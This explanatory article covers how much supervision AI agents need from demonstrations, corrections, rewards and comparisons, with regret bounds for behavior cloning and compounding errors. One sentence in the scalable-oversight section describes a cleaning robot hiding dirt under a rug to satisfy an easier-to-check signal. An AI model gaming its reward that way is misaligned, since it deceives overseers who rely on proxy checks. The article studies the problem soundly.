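# How much oversight is needed from demonstrations, corrections, rewards and comparisons

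## The four forms of supervision and how they are counted

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by looking at the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers train agents partly on supervision from an overseer, who can be a person or another model. Supervision comes in four main forms. An overseer can carry out the task for the agent to copy (a demonstration), show the right move at a point the agent reached by itself (a correction), score the agent's work (a reward), or say which of two attempts is better (a comparison). Imitation learning trains an agent on demonstrations and corrections, and reinforcement learning trains it on rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, usually starts from comparisons.

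According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the best form of feedback for teaching an agent may depend on the task, the user and the agent, and may change as the agent learns. One factor it lists is the length of the task. Work it reviews suggests that telling an agent what to do is more efficient for short tasks, while describing what is good or bad is more efficient for long ones.

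### A bug repaired in 50 turns

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a calendar library that rejects 29 February. The agent reads the bug report, then issues commands to list the files, search for a function, edit a line, run the tests and submit a patch. Each command and its output make one turn, and the repair takes 50 turns. This length is realistic, since *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the longest runs on such tasks at about 80 turns.

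In a **demonstration**, the programmer fixes the bug herself with the agent's tools, from the first command to the patch. The record contains 50 situations and the command she chose in each.

An **on-policy correction** starts from the agent's own run ("on-policy" means data that the agent's own behavior produces). At turn 12 the agent opens the wrong file. The programmer writes the command she would have given at that point, perhaps a search of the test log for the failing function. She can also take over and finish the job. Lauffer and colleagues give an example in which the overseer is a stronger model. After the weaker model had failed for 29 turns to find a bug, the stronger one took over, found it, and wrote and tested a patch that solved the problem.

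A reward can be a **step reward**, which scores each turn, or an **outcome reward**, which gives the whole attempt a single score. Step rewards might be +1 for a search that narrows the problem down, 0 for a repeated command and −1 for an edit that breaks something. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) gave their coding agent 1 if the final patch passed the tests and 0 if it failed, and no reward for earlier turns. During training, they also penalized attempts that ran too long. Someone had to write the tests, but no one has to review the attempts.

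For a **comparison**, the agent repairs the bug twice. One patch adds a special case for 29 February, and the other fixes the leap-year rule. Both pass the tests. The programmer reads both and picks the second. Her choice records which patch she prefers, but not by how much.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines the forms in much the same way. By these definitions, the programmer can record a demonstration before the agent exists, because it doesn't refer to anything the agent did, whereas corrections, scores and comparisons must wait for the particular behavior they respond to. The forms also call for different skills. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can find it easier to judge behavior than to demonstrate it. For example,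 someone who couldn't repair the calendar library can still enter 29 February and check the result.

We can roughly estimate the most information one piece of feedback can give the agent by treating every form as a choice from a set of options. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) takes up this formalism from Jeon and colleagues. If ten commands are sensible at every turn, a 50-turn demonstration picks one of 10⁵⁰ sequences, which is about 166 bits. A correction picks one of ten commands, which is about 3.3 bits. A pass/fail score or a comparison without ties carries at most one bit. The real figures are lower, because any programmer would have typed many of the expert's commands. These limits also don't account for the programmer's time, and demonstrations take the longest.

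### Terms and symbols

A **state** is everything the agent can base its next decision on. For a coding agent, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the state as the initial prompt plus every command and output so far. The agent can't see the full condition of the computer, including files it has never opened. Because the state includes this whole history of commands and outputs, two attempts that differ at turn 3 never share a state again, even if both end up in the same file.

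An **action** is what the agent does in a state, here a command together with any reasoning the model writes before it. A **policy** π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A **trajectory** is one complete attempt, recorded as a sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H, and the **horizon** H is the number of decisions in it. H depends on what counts as a decision. In the running example, each turn is a decision, so a repair with 50 turns has H = 50. If each token, a short piece of text written by the language model, counted as a decision instead, the same repair with 200 tokens per turn would have H = 10,000.

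Each action earns a reward r_h, which may be zero. The **reward range** R is the largest total that one trajectory can earn. Pass/fail scoring has R = 1. If every turn can earn up to one point, R is 50. A loss of half a point is then 1 percent of the total, while under pass/fail scoring the same loss means half of all repairs. The average total reward of a policy over many attempts is

J(π) = E_π [ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ]

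and with pass/fail scoring J is simply the share of bugs that the agent repairs.

An **expert** is an overseer whose behavior the agent should match. If π* is the expert's policy and π̂ is the trained agent's policy, the **regret** is J(π*) − J(π̂). For example, the regret is 0.15 if the programmer repairs 80 percent of bugs and the agent repairs 65 percent. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) stresses that the expert can be any policy and need not be the best one. Zero regret therefore means that the agent does as well as the programmer, who also makes mistakes, and an agent that outdoes its expert has negative regret. Training on rewards or comparisons may involve no expert, and theorists then measure regret against some other reference, often the best policy possible. Regrets measured against different references are not comparable, even if their formulas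 look similar.

### What a sample-complexity bound gives

A sample-complexity bound ties the amount of supervision to the regret. Foster and colleagues prove one for behavior cloning, the plainest kind of imitation learning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions in recorded demonstrations. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, then with high probability

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ R · log|Π| / n

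where n is the number of demonstrations, Π is the policy class (every policy that the training could possibly produce), |Π| is the size of that class, and the sign ≲ hides a constant factor. The logarithm is there because each demonstration can rule out a share of the wrong candidates at once. Turned around, the formula gives the supervision that suffices for a regret of ε: about R · log|Π| / ε demonstrations. With pass/fail scoring, a million candidate policies and a target of 0.1, that comes to 13.8 / 0.1, or 138 demonstrations times the constant. Halving the target doubles the number.

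The bound assumes realizability, meaning that Π contains the expert's policy. This assumption fails when a small model copies an expert whose reasoning it cannot reproduce. The bound is also a worst-case guarantee over every task that fits the assumptions, so a particular task may need far fewer demonstrations. Showing that no method could manage with fewer demonstrations than the bound states takes a separate proof, called a lower bound.

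The absolute numbers are useless for planning. A model with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 64 billion possible settings, and would need more than 400 billion demonstrations for a regret of 0.1 according to the formula. Li and colleagues trained a model of that size to repair bugs on 2,338 tasks. Their model could already write code before this training, which a count of all possible settings ignores. Foster and colleagues acknowledge an important gap between theory and practice, and attribute it to assumptions that are often too coarse. The bounds are useful for showing how the need for supervision changes with H, R or the permitted regret, and whether it grows faster for one form than for another.

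They also leave out how long each label takes to produce. The n in the formula is the number of demonstrations, whether each takes a minute or a day.

### Three units of count

Supervision can be counted in trajectories, in labeled states (states paired with the expert's action or a score), or in hours of human work. The running example has the following counts in the first two units.

| What the overseer gives | Whose attempt | Trajectories | Labeled states |
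|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | the expert's | 1 | 50 |
| One on-policy correction of a single turn | the agent's | 1 | 1 |
| Step rewards for one attempt | the agent's | 1 | 50 |
| One outcome reward | the agent's | 1 | 0 |
| One comparison | usually the agent's | 2 | 0 |

Ten demonstrations yield 500 labeled states, the same number as 500 single corrections. But each correction comes from a different run, so the corrections amount to fifty times as much supervision when counted in trajectories.

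The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Foster and colleagues proved that, when trajectories are the unit, methods that question the expert during training cannot in general improve on behavior cloning. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labeled states instead. In their method, the agent completes a run, the expert labels one randomly chosen state from it, and the agent updates its policy before the next run. They proved a better guarantee for this method than for behavior cloning, provided that the expert can recover easily from the agent's mistakes and that a correction does not cost too much more than one recorded state-action pair (they call the ratio of the two costs C). The two theorems are compatible because an expert who labels all 50 turns of a run gives every answer before the agent learns from any of them, whereas with single labels each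 answer can influence the next question.

Neither unit measures time, which is what matters to the programmer with forty hours. When Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) timed feedback on a car-racing game in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, 2,205 step labels took about an hour, as did 500 comparisons. The relative effort also varies from person to person. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), a study of robots that learn from human co-workers, assumes that a comparison takes 20 units of effort and that demonstrating a skill takes 50 for an experienced teacher and 200 for a novice. These figures were not measured, but if they are roughly right, a demonstration takes as much effort as two and a half comparisons for the experienced teacher and ten for the novice.

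Oversight by a model takes computation instead of human hours. Li and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter model as the expert, and it supplied an action at every state of every run. Few human experts would be willing to do that. Such experiments can show how many labels an agent needs, but not whether people could provide that many.

### Where the question comes from

The questions of what an agent can learn from an expert and how much supervision the expert has time to give predate language models. In the late 1980s, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. He trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labeled with the correct steering direction, and hoped to have it learn from a human driver next. He already saw that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would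 also need to see how to return to the center of the road after a mistake.

A good driver never shows how to recover after straying, so Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* generated the missing examples. A person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour. Software made seven copies of each camera image shifted to the left and seven shifted to the right, as if the van had strayed, and calculated the steering that would bring it back. This turned about 50 images from the drive into some 750 labeled ones, and the network went on to drive at up to 20 miles per hour. The human supervision was therefore one trajectory and five minutes of driving, while software computed most of the labels from geometry. For a coding agent, no simple formula gives the right command after it has edited the wrong file, so an overseer has to supply it.

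*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) named the problem of limited supervision "scalable oversight". Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose true objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can inspect every training example for that long, so developers fall back on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, which a robot can hide under a rug. The paper proposed studying agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of steps or attempts but are evaluated on all of them. As a first experiment, it suggested showing the reward on a random 10 percent of attempts in simple control tasks and checking whether the agent still learns nearly as fast. In a more interesting version, the agent asks for the rewards that would teach it most.

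Researchers also use "scalable oversight" for work that people could not judge however long they looked. The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that a more mundane case is more central, in which a person would eventually understand any single action but the agent takes too many of them. Coding agents fit that description. Golubev and colleagues selected 7,249 training tasks and sampled ten attempts each time a task came up. At 50 turns per attempt and one minute per turn, reading all the attempts from a single pass through those tasks would take about 60,000 hours, or thirty working years.

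*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects human oversight to stay expensive and describes the remedy that was becoming more common at the time, which is to have a cheaper AI model do most of the judging. The model can judge far more actions than people can, but it is less accurate than careful human review and typically weaker than the agent it oversees.

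## How errors grow when an agent copies demonstrations

Behavior cloning treats the 50 turns of the programmer's demonstration as 50 separate exercises, and adjusts the policy so that it gives her commands a higher probability. The usual measure of failure is the logarithmic loss,

L(π) = − Σ log π(a_h | s_h)

where the sum runs over every pair of state and action in every demonstration. A pair adds 0.01 to the loss if the policy gave her command a probability of 0.99, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. With language models, developers call this supervised fine-tuning. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on agents that operate websites, applies it to everything a teacher model wrote, so each word of the reasoning counts as much as each word of the action that follows.

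The method needs no rewards, and nobody has to run the agent before training ends. But the agent trains only on situations from the expert's runs, and in use it faces situations that its own actions helped create. If the agent opens the wrong file at turn 12, the history it faces at turn 13 appears in no demonstration, because the programmer never opened that file. This difference between the states in training and those the agent meets when it acts is called **covariate shift**. A policy may predict 99 percent of the programmer's commands in fresh recordings, but that accuracy was measured only in situations a good programmer gets into.

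In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a limit on the harm the other situations can do, a regret bound that grows with the square of the horizon. Researchers still rely on this result, and in October 2026 *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* repeated the argument to explain why errors compound in web agents trained by behavior cloning.

### The quadratic argument

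The argument starts from an error rate ε, the share of turns on which the policy would choose a different action from the expert's. This rate covers only states the expert reached, because the recordings contain no others. In an example with ε = 0.01 and a horizon of 50 turns, each turn gives up to one unit of reward and the expert earns all 50. If a mistake lost only that turn's reward, the agent would lose half a unit per run on average.

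Now suppose that the agent never recovers. After its first mistake it is in unfamiliar territory, where ε provides no information about its accuracy, so in the worst case it earns nothing more. A first mistake at turn t then forfeits that turn and all later ones, which makes H − t + 1 units. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write out the sum. The first mistake falls on turn t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), so the expected loss is

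Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (H − t + 1) ≤ ε · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε · H(H + 1)/2

For the 50-turn repair, this gives at most 0.01 × (50 × 51)/2 = 12.75 of the 50 units. The exact sum is 10.9, a little lower than the bound, because the bound leaves out the factor (1 − ε)^(t−1), the chance that the agent has made no error before turn t.

| Turns | Loss if a mistake costs one turn | Exact loss if the first mistake ends all reward | Bound |
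|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 12.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 50.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 401.7 | 500 (everything) |

In the 500-turn task, the agent earns about 98 units on average. A longer task would add almost nothing, because an agent that slips once in a hundred turns seldom gets much past turn 500. If the task grew tenfold, the error rate would have to fall about tenfold for the agent to lose the same share of the available units.

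*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the theorem to say that the policy loses at most εH² more units than the expert, which is 25 units here and about twice the sum above. The bound is larger because the theorem fixes only the average error rate over all turns, while the sum assumed the same rate on every turn. Suppose the policy copies the expert perfectly except on turn 1, where it goes wrong half the time. Its average error rate over 50 turns is still 0.01, but half of its runs fail from the start, so it loses 25 units on average. An accuracy figure averaged over whole recordings can therefore hide the most damaging errors.

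The growth doesn't depend on a permanent catastrophe. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which a program predicts a sequence one output at a time. In training, it always sees the correct previous output, and in use it sees its own. The expected number of mistakes over H outputs is

H/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

which comes to 9.4 mistakes for 50 outputs and an error rate of 1 percent. The formula describes a chain of yes/no outputs in which one slip makes all the following outputs wrong until another slip flips the chain back. Even with this kind of accidental recovery, the program makes almost twenty times as many mistakes as its error rate would suggest.

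Each assumption in the derivation can fail, which changes the result. Many mistakes are reversible. For example, an agent that opens the wrong file can usually close it and carry on. The reward may also have a different scale. Under pass/fail scoring, a failed run loses one unit of reward whether the agent went wrong at turn 3 or turn 48, so the regret is at most the probability of making any mistake. This probability never exceeds εH. With a 1 percent chance of a mistake per turn over 50 turns, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent. So one factor of H in the classical bound comes from the chance of making a mistake, and the other comes from the reward still to be earned.

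### When every step has its own rule

The εH² bound takes the error rate as given. A developer can't use it to work out how many demonstrations are needed to reach a certain error rate, or whether a better method than behavior cloning would avoid the quadratic growth. The worst-case example in Ross and Bagnell's paper doesn't answer these questions either, because Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning can copy the expert perfectly in that example after a single demonstration. The loss arises only if one assumes a policy that errs at rate ε.

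They therefore asked how the regret depends on the number of demonstrations, n, in a tabular problem, the simplest setting theorists use. The policy in such a problem is a lookup table with one entry per state, and the agent learns nothing about one state from another. The policy may also differ at every step, so there is a separate table for each of the H steps. An agent that has seen the expert's action in some state at step 7 still knows nothing about the right action in the same state at step 8.

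Behavior cloning fills in every entry that some demonstration covers, and with an expert who always acts the same way, those entries are correct. Errors can come only from states that no demonstration visited at that step. Consider a state that the expert visits at step 7 with probability p. All n demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected error rate. Common states add little because the demonstrations almost certainly cover them, and very rare states add little because the agent hardly ever gets there. The worst value is p = 1/(n + 1), a state that the expert visits about once in the whole data set. Adding up over S states gives an expected error rate of less than half of S/n, and the εH² bound turns this into a regret of order

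S · H² / n

Rajaraman and colleagues built a problem from these worst-case states to prove that no method can do better in general. At each step, the agent enters a randomly drawn state. One state is common, and each of the others has probability 1/(n + 1). The expert's action leads to the next draw, and any other action leads to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the run.

With 999 demonstrations and 100 rare states, for example, each rare state has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at every step. The demonstrations miss a given rare state at a given step with probability 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37 percent. The agent therefore has no information about its state in about 3.7 percent of all steps, and a wrong guess there ends the run. A better algorithm can't help, because the demonstrations don't show the right action in those states. The bound applies even if the agent can question the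 expert while it practices.

Knowing how the environment responds to each action does help. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method that uses this knowledge. It copies the expert wherever the demonstrations allow, and elsewhere picks actions that make the agent's visits to states resemble those in a second batch of demonstrations. Regret then grows with H^1.5 instead of H², which reduces it by a factor of about seven for 50 steps, ignoring constants. They also proved that even with this knowledge, no method can get below order S·H/n. The method mainly shows that the improvement is possible, because the optimization it requires is intractable in general.

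If the agent is to lose no more than a fixed share of the total reward, the number of demonstrations has to grow in proportion to the task's length, H. Each demonstration also gets longer, so the expert's time grows with the square of H. A task ten times as long would need ten times as many demonstrations, each ten times as long, so the expert would have to do a hundred times the work.

### A bound in which the horizon drops out

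Foster and colleagues' bound on the regret against a consistent expert shows that this need not happen. In full, for a policy class that contains the expert's policy and training that minimizes the logarithmic loss, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

There is no separate factor of H. The earlier example, with a million candidate policies, pass/fail scoring and a permitted regret of 0.1, called for 138 demonstrations. With δ = 0.05, the constants raise that number to 1,400, whether the repair has 50 turns or 5,000.

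The proof uses the probability p that the agent departs from the expert's choice at least once during a run, rather than the per-turn error rate. If the agent never departs, it earns exactly what the expert would have earned. Otherwise it earns at most R less, where R is the whole reward range. The regret is therefore at most R · p.

That alone isn't much use, because p seems to concern the agent's own runs, and the recordings contain only the expert's. The proof's central step shows that the probability is the same in both. Suppose the programmer and the agent start from the same bug report on two identical computers, and any chance events turn out the same. As long as they choose the same commands, they see the same outputs, so their runs can separate only after they first disagree. Checking the agent's choices along the programmer's run therefore gives the same probability of a disagreement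 as checking the programmer's choices along the agent's run. Covariate shift begins only after the first disagreement, and by then the proof already counts the entire run as failed.

Estimating p from demonstrations is an ordinary statistical problem. The simplest case is when all the candidate policies are deterministic. Training then returns a policy that agrees with every recorded action. Suppose a bad candidate departs from the expert in 10 percent of runs. It agrees with a single demonstration with probability 0.9, and with 160 of them with probability 0.9¹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 21 million. If there are a million candidates this bad, the chance that even one of them agrees with all 160 is below 5 percent. The length of the demonstrations doesn't affect this result, because the calculation counts whole demonstrations. The figure of 160 is much lower than 1,400 because the general theorem also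 covers policies that choose at random, and its constants are larger than necessary.

For those policies, the guarantee depends on the choice of loss. The logarithms of the probabilities at each turn add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole demonstration. Minimizing the log loss, which is the negative of this sum, selects the policy under which the complete recordings are most probable. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the resulting guarantee, which bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the agent's distributions over entire trajectories. This distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With high probability it is at most 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n, which again does not depend on H. For an expert who never varies, p can't exceed this distance, and multiplying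 by R gives the regret bound up to a constant factor. Other common losses, such as the squared error or a plain count of wrong actions, come with weaker guarantees as the horizon grows.

### Why the two results agree

Both theorems are correct, although one seems to imply that the need for demonstrations grows with the length of the task and the other that it doesn't. The classical table of losses held ε at 1 percent while the horizon went from 10 to 500. Holding ε fixed assumes that longer demonstrations teach the agent no more than short ones.

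For the same million deterministic candidates, the elimination argument shows that 34 demonstrations are enough to keep p at or below about 39 percent, with the same 5 percent risk of bad luck. If mistakes are spread evenly, this corresponds to an error rate of 1 percent per turn in a 50-turn task. The rate falls to 0.1 percent in a 500-turn task, because each demonstration contains ten times as many examples of the expert's behavior. Under the classical formula, the agent loses about a quarter of the reward in both cases.

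Longer demonstrations help in this way only if the policy uses the same rule at different steps, which theorists call **parameter sharing**. The problem that Rajaraman and colleagues constructed rules this out because each step has a separate table. Suppose instead that the expert's action depends only on the state, and the agent keeps one table for all 50 steps. The same 999 demonstrations now give 49,950 chances to see each rare state. The probability of missing a given rare state falls from 37 percent to about 2 in 10²², even though the data and the consequences of a mistake are unchanged.

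Foster and colleagues' formula accounts for this through the size of the policy class, |Π|. With S states and A possible actions, there are A^S ways to fill in one table shared across all steps, and A^(S·H) ways to fill in a separate table for each of H steps. The logarithm, log|Π|, is S · log A for the shared table and H times that for the separate ones. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, these values are 230 and 11,513. The other factor of H comes from the reward range.

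| Policy class | Regret bound with pass/fail scoring (R = 1) | Regret bound with one unit per turn (R = H) |
|---|---|---|
| One table for all steps | S · log A / n | S · H · log A / n |
| A separate table for each step | S · H · log A / n | S · H² · log A / n |

The bottom right entry matches Rajaraman and colleagues' H² result, apart from the factor log A. The top right entry still contains H, but the total reward grows at the same rate, so the share that the agent loses stays constant. This is easy to overlook when papers fix R = H from the start. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), for instance, summarizes Foster and colleagues' bound as H · log|Π|/n, where the H can be mistaken for a penalty on long tasks even when the reward grows with them.

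Neural networks roughly belong in the top row. A language model applies the same weights at turn 3 and at turn 300, so its policy class doesn't grow with the length of the run. But a longer task may require a larger part of that class. If 500-turn repairs involve database migrations and 50-turn repairs never do, the agent has more to learn from the longer ones. The bound removes the penalty for length itself, but not for this added difficulty.

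The change still saves the programmer a lot of work. When the number of demonstrations can stay constant, a task ten times as long takes her ten times the work instead of a hundred times. But that is a large increase if a single demonstration takes a day.

### Experts who don't always do the same thing

Few people type the same command every time they face the same situation. For an expert whose policy includes some randomness, Foster and colleagues proved a weaker bound. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, it is

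J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ √( σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + R · log(|Π|/δ) / n

The second term has the same form as before. The first contains a variance σ², which measures how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome. At each turn, the reward the expert can expect can change once she chooses an action. The variance is the square of this change, averaged over her possible choices and situations, then added up over all turns.

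If the programmer picks at random between two search commands that work equally well, her choice doesn't affect her chance of success, so it adds nothing to σ². Suppose instead that at one turn she tosses a coin to decide whether to rewrite a function, which leads to a successful repair 90 percent of the time, or patch it, which succeeds 70 percent of the time. Her chance of success is 0.8 before the toss, and either choice moves it by 0.1, so σ² is 0.01. With 168 demonstrations and the same million candidates, the first term is about 0.03 and the second about 0.1, so her coin tosses hardly matter.

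In the worst case, σ² can approach the order of R², and the first term dominates. The bound becomes R · √(log|Π|/n), which still has no separate factor of H, but halving the permitted regret now takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Under pass/fail scoring, a regret of 0.1 would take on the order of 1,700 demonstrations, compared with about 170 for an expert who never varies. Both figures leave out constant factors.

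The rate is slower because one demonstration rules out less when the expert's choices vary. If the expert always does the same thing in a given situation, seeing her take a single action that a candidate policy would not take eliminates that policy. But if she chooses between two actions with equal odds, a candidate policy that chooses between them with odds of 55 to 45 can produce every recording she could make, and only the frequencies over many recordings can distinguish the two.

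In the tabular setting, Rajaraman and colleagues found almost no penalty for a randomizing expert. An agent that copies the frequencies it observed, and guesses in unseen states, has an expected regret of order S · H² · log(n)/n, which is worse than with a consistent expert by only a logarithmic factor. Observed frequencies are too high as often as they are too low, so the gains and losses cancel on average over many possible sets of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues' bound has to hold for nearly every individual set, including those in which the expert happened to choose the worse option unusually often, so it is more relevant to a developer who collects demonstrations only once.

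### Longer runs in simulation

Foster and colleagues also tested whether the horizon matters in practice. They used a trained neural network as the expert, recorded its runs, and trained a new network of the same architecture on the recordings by minimizing the logarithmic loss. They repeated this with different horizons and numbers of demonstrations, and rescaled the rewards so that a longer run couldn't earn more just for being longer. If the error rate per step had stayed the same, the rescaled regret should have risen roughly in proportion to the horizon.

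In the Walker2d task, where a simulated two-legged figure has to walk by controlling its joints, the regret for a given number of demonstrations was about the same at every horizon. In the Atari game BeamRider, where the player picks one of a few joystick moves at each step, regret fell slightly as the horizon grew, so the additional examples in each demonstration more than made up for the additional opportunities to fail.

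Foster and colleagues tested language generation with strings of brackets. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, received the beginning of a string and had to continue it so that every opening bracket was closed. One wrong bracket can make the whole string invalid, so the task is a small version of pass/fail scoring. The researchers see these experiments as support for the theory. Length and difficulty can be hard to separate in the bracket task, because a longer string may require the network to track more open brackets at once.

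All of these tests favored behavior cloning in one respect, because a student with the same architecture and inputs as the expert can represent the expert's policy exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by giving the experts the full state of a simulated body, including velocities, and the students only the last three camera images. The tasks were a running two-legged walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid, with horizons between 50 and 450 steps and five training runs for each combination.

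This time, the regret of behavior cloning rose strongly with the number of steps, even after Song and colleagues rescaled the rewards to between 0 and 1 and divided the regret by the student's average error in predicting actions. Foster and colleagues had also kept the scale of their rewards fixed. Song and colleagues suggest that the more fundamental cause of compounding errors is a student that cannot represent its expert, rather than a shortage of demonstrations. The contrast between the two results is what we would expect from the theory, though the comparison isn't perfectly clean. The two teams used similar but different tasks, and two continuous movements never match exactly.

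Rohatgi and colleagues had worked out that theory earlier the same year. When the expert's policy lies outside the class, minimizing the logarithmic loss can return a policy much worse than the best one available, and the gap grows with the horizon H. In their example, the class contains a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is, say, 0.001, but training returns one whose squared distance is of order 0.001 × H, or about 0.5 for 500 steps. They proved that, in the worst case, every loss that sums separate penalties for each step has this weakness. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid it, but the known general method for extracting that information requires too much computation.

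The classical argument applies again when the student can't see or can't compute what the expert relies on. Such a student will keep making mistakes at some rate per turn however many demonstrations it receives, and the rate won't fall as the recordings get longer, so a fixed ε is a realistic assumption. A coding agent may be in this position if the programmer it copies settled a question by asking a colleague, because the recording shows the command she typed afterwards but not the conversation.

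## Conditions under which demonstrations fall short

Foster and colleagues' bound does not depend on the horizon, but it requires that the agent can repeat the expert's actions exactly, that the recordings show the behavior we want, and that the policy class contains the expert's policy. If any of these conditions fails, the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the horizon, or no number may be enough.

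### Actions on a continuous scale

A coding agent can repeat an action exactly because it picks tokens from a finite list, but a robot's action usually consists of real numbers, such as a steering angle. If the driver turned the wheel by 3.7126 degrees and the policy outputs 3.71, the prediction is excellent but not an exact match. In the horizon-free proof, a run counts as failed from the first disagreement, so every run would fail at step 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the average error falls to 1/n with n exact samples, while the probability of matching the expert exactly stays at zero.

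A useful bound therefore has to follow what happens to small errors over time. One might expect them to stay small in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues assumed such stability both when the system is left alone (open loop) and when the expert controls it (closed loop). They still proved that the learned policy's error in use can be of order

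1.05^H · ε_n

up to a cap, where ε_n is the error achievable on the expert's own states with n demonstrations. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps, 131 for 100 and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the policy can add a correction u₁ to the first. With one choice of the construction's parameter, the rules for x₁ are

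System A: next x₁ = 1.4 x₁ + 0.6 x₂ + u₁

System B: next x₁ = −0.9 x₁ + 0.6 x₂ + u₁

Left alone, both systems settle at zero, but system A does so only because x₂ reacts to x₁ and pulls it back. The expert in each system cancels the influence of x₂ by choosing u₁ = −0.6 x₂. Each expert also responds to x₁ itself, with −1.4 x₁ in system A and +0.9 x₁ in system B. The demonstrations never show these responses because x₁ is zero throughout this part of the recordings.

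A learner that copies −0.6 x₂ removes the pull that kept system A stable. It must also choose a response a · x₁ to deviations it has never seen. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + a in system A and by −0.9 + a in system B. Deviations shrink in system A only if a is below −0.4, and in system B only if a is above −0.1. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes deviations grow by 15 percent per step in both systems, so a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. The initial deviation comes from another region of the state space, where the learner can only estimate the curve that the expert's action follows.

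Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a version of this problem, random actions outperformed all the learned policies. Behavior cloning also performed worse in use as training continued, while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, so a developer watching that error would have thought the policy was improving.

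The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, provided that the resulting policy is smooth, has no memory, and is either deterministic or adds the same kind of noise in every state. A policy with memory could try one action, see how x₁ responds, and work out which system it is in. But if the system may be unstable when left alone, the worst-case factor becomes 2^H, which multiplies the error by about a thousand over ten steps, and no policy, even one with memory, can avoid it.

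### Action chunking and noise injection

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two remedies that roboticists already used. In one of them, action chunking, the policy looks at the state once and outputs several actions, which the robot carries out without looking again. The exponential growth in deviations came from the policy's reactions to them. During a chunk the policy can't react, and the system's own stability shrinks the deviation.

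With long enough chunks of actions, the policy's error in use stays within a constant factor of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system's stability and how sharply the policy reacts. The guarantee requires a system that is stable when left alone, and a learned policy that would stabilize its own implicit model of the system, even if that model is wrong. It also requires the robot to execute the whole chunk, so it doesn't hold if the robot predicts ten actions but carries out only one before predicting again.

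Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a low-level controller keeps them close to the commanded position. In a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks of actions sharply raised the success rate. Chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller.

Noise injection works even for systems that are unstable on their own. Software adds a small random disturbance to each of the expert's commands before the robot executes it, but records the command the expert intended. The demonstrations then show how the expert recovers from small deviations, corrections that Pomerleau had to calculate from geometry. Zhang and colleagues proved that with noise injection, error grows at most in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially.

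This guarantee requires smooth dynamics and policies, and an expert that can keep the system stable. The data should also include runs both with and without added noise. Noisy runs drift from the expert's usual path, and a learner trained only on them can be left with an error that more data doesn't remove. The noise needs no careful design because it pushes the system furthest in the directions where mistakes grow fastest.

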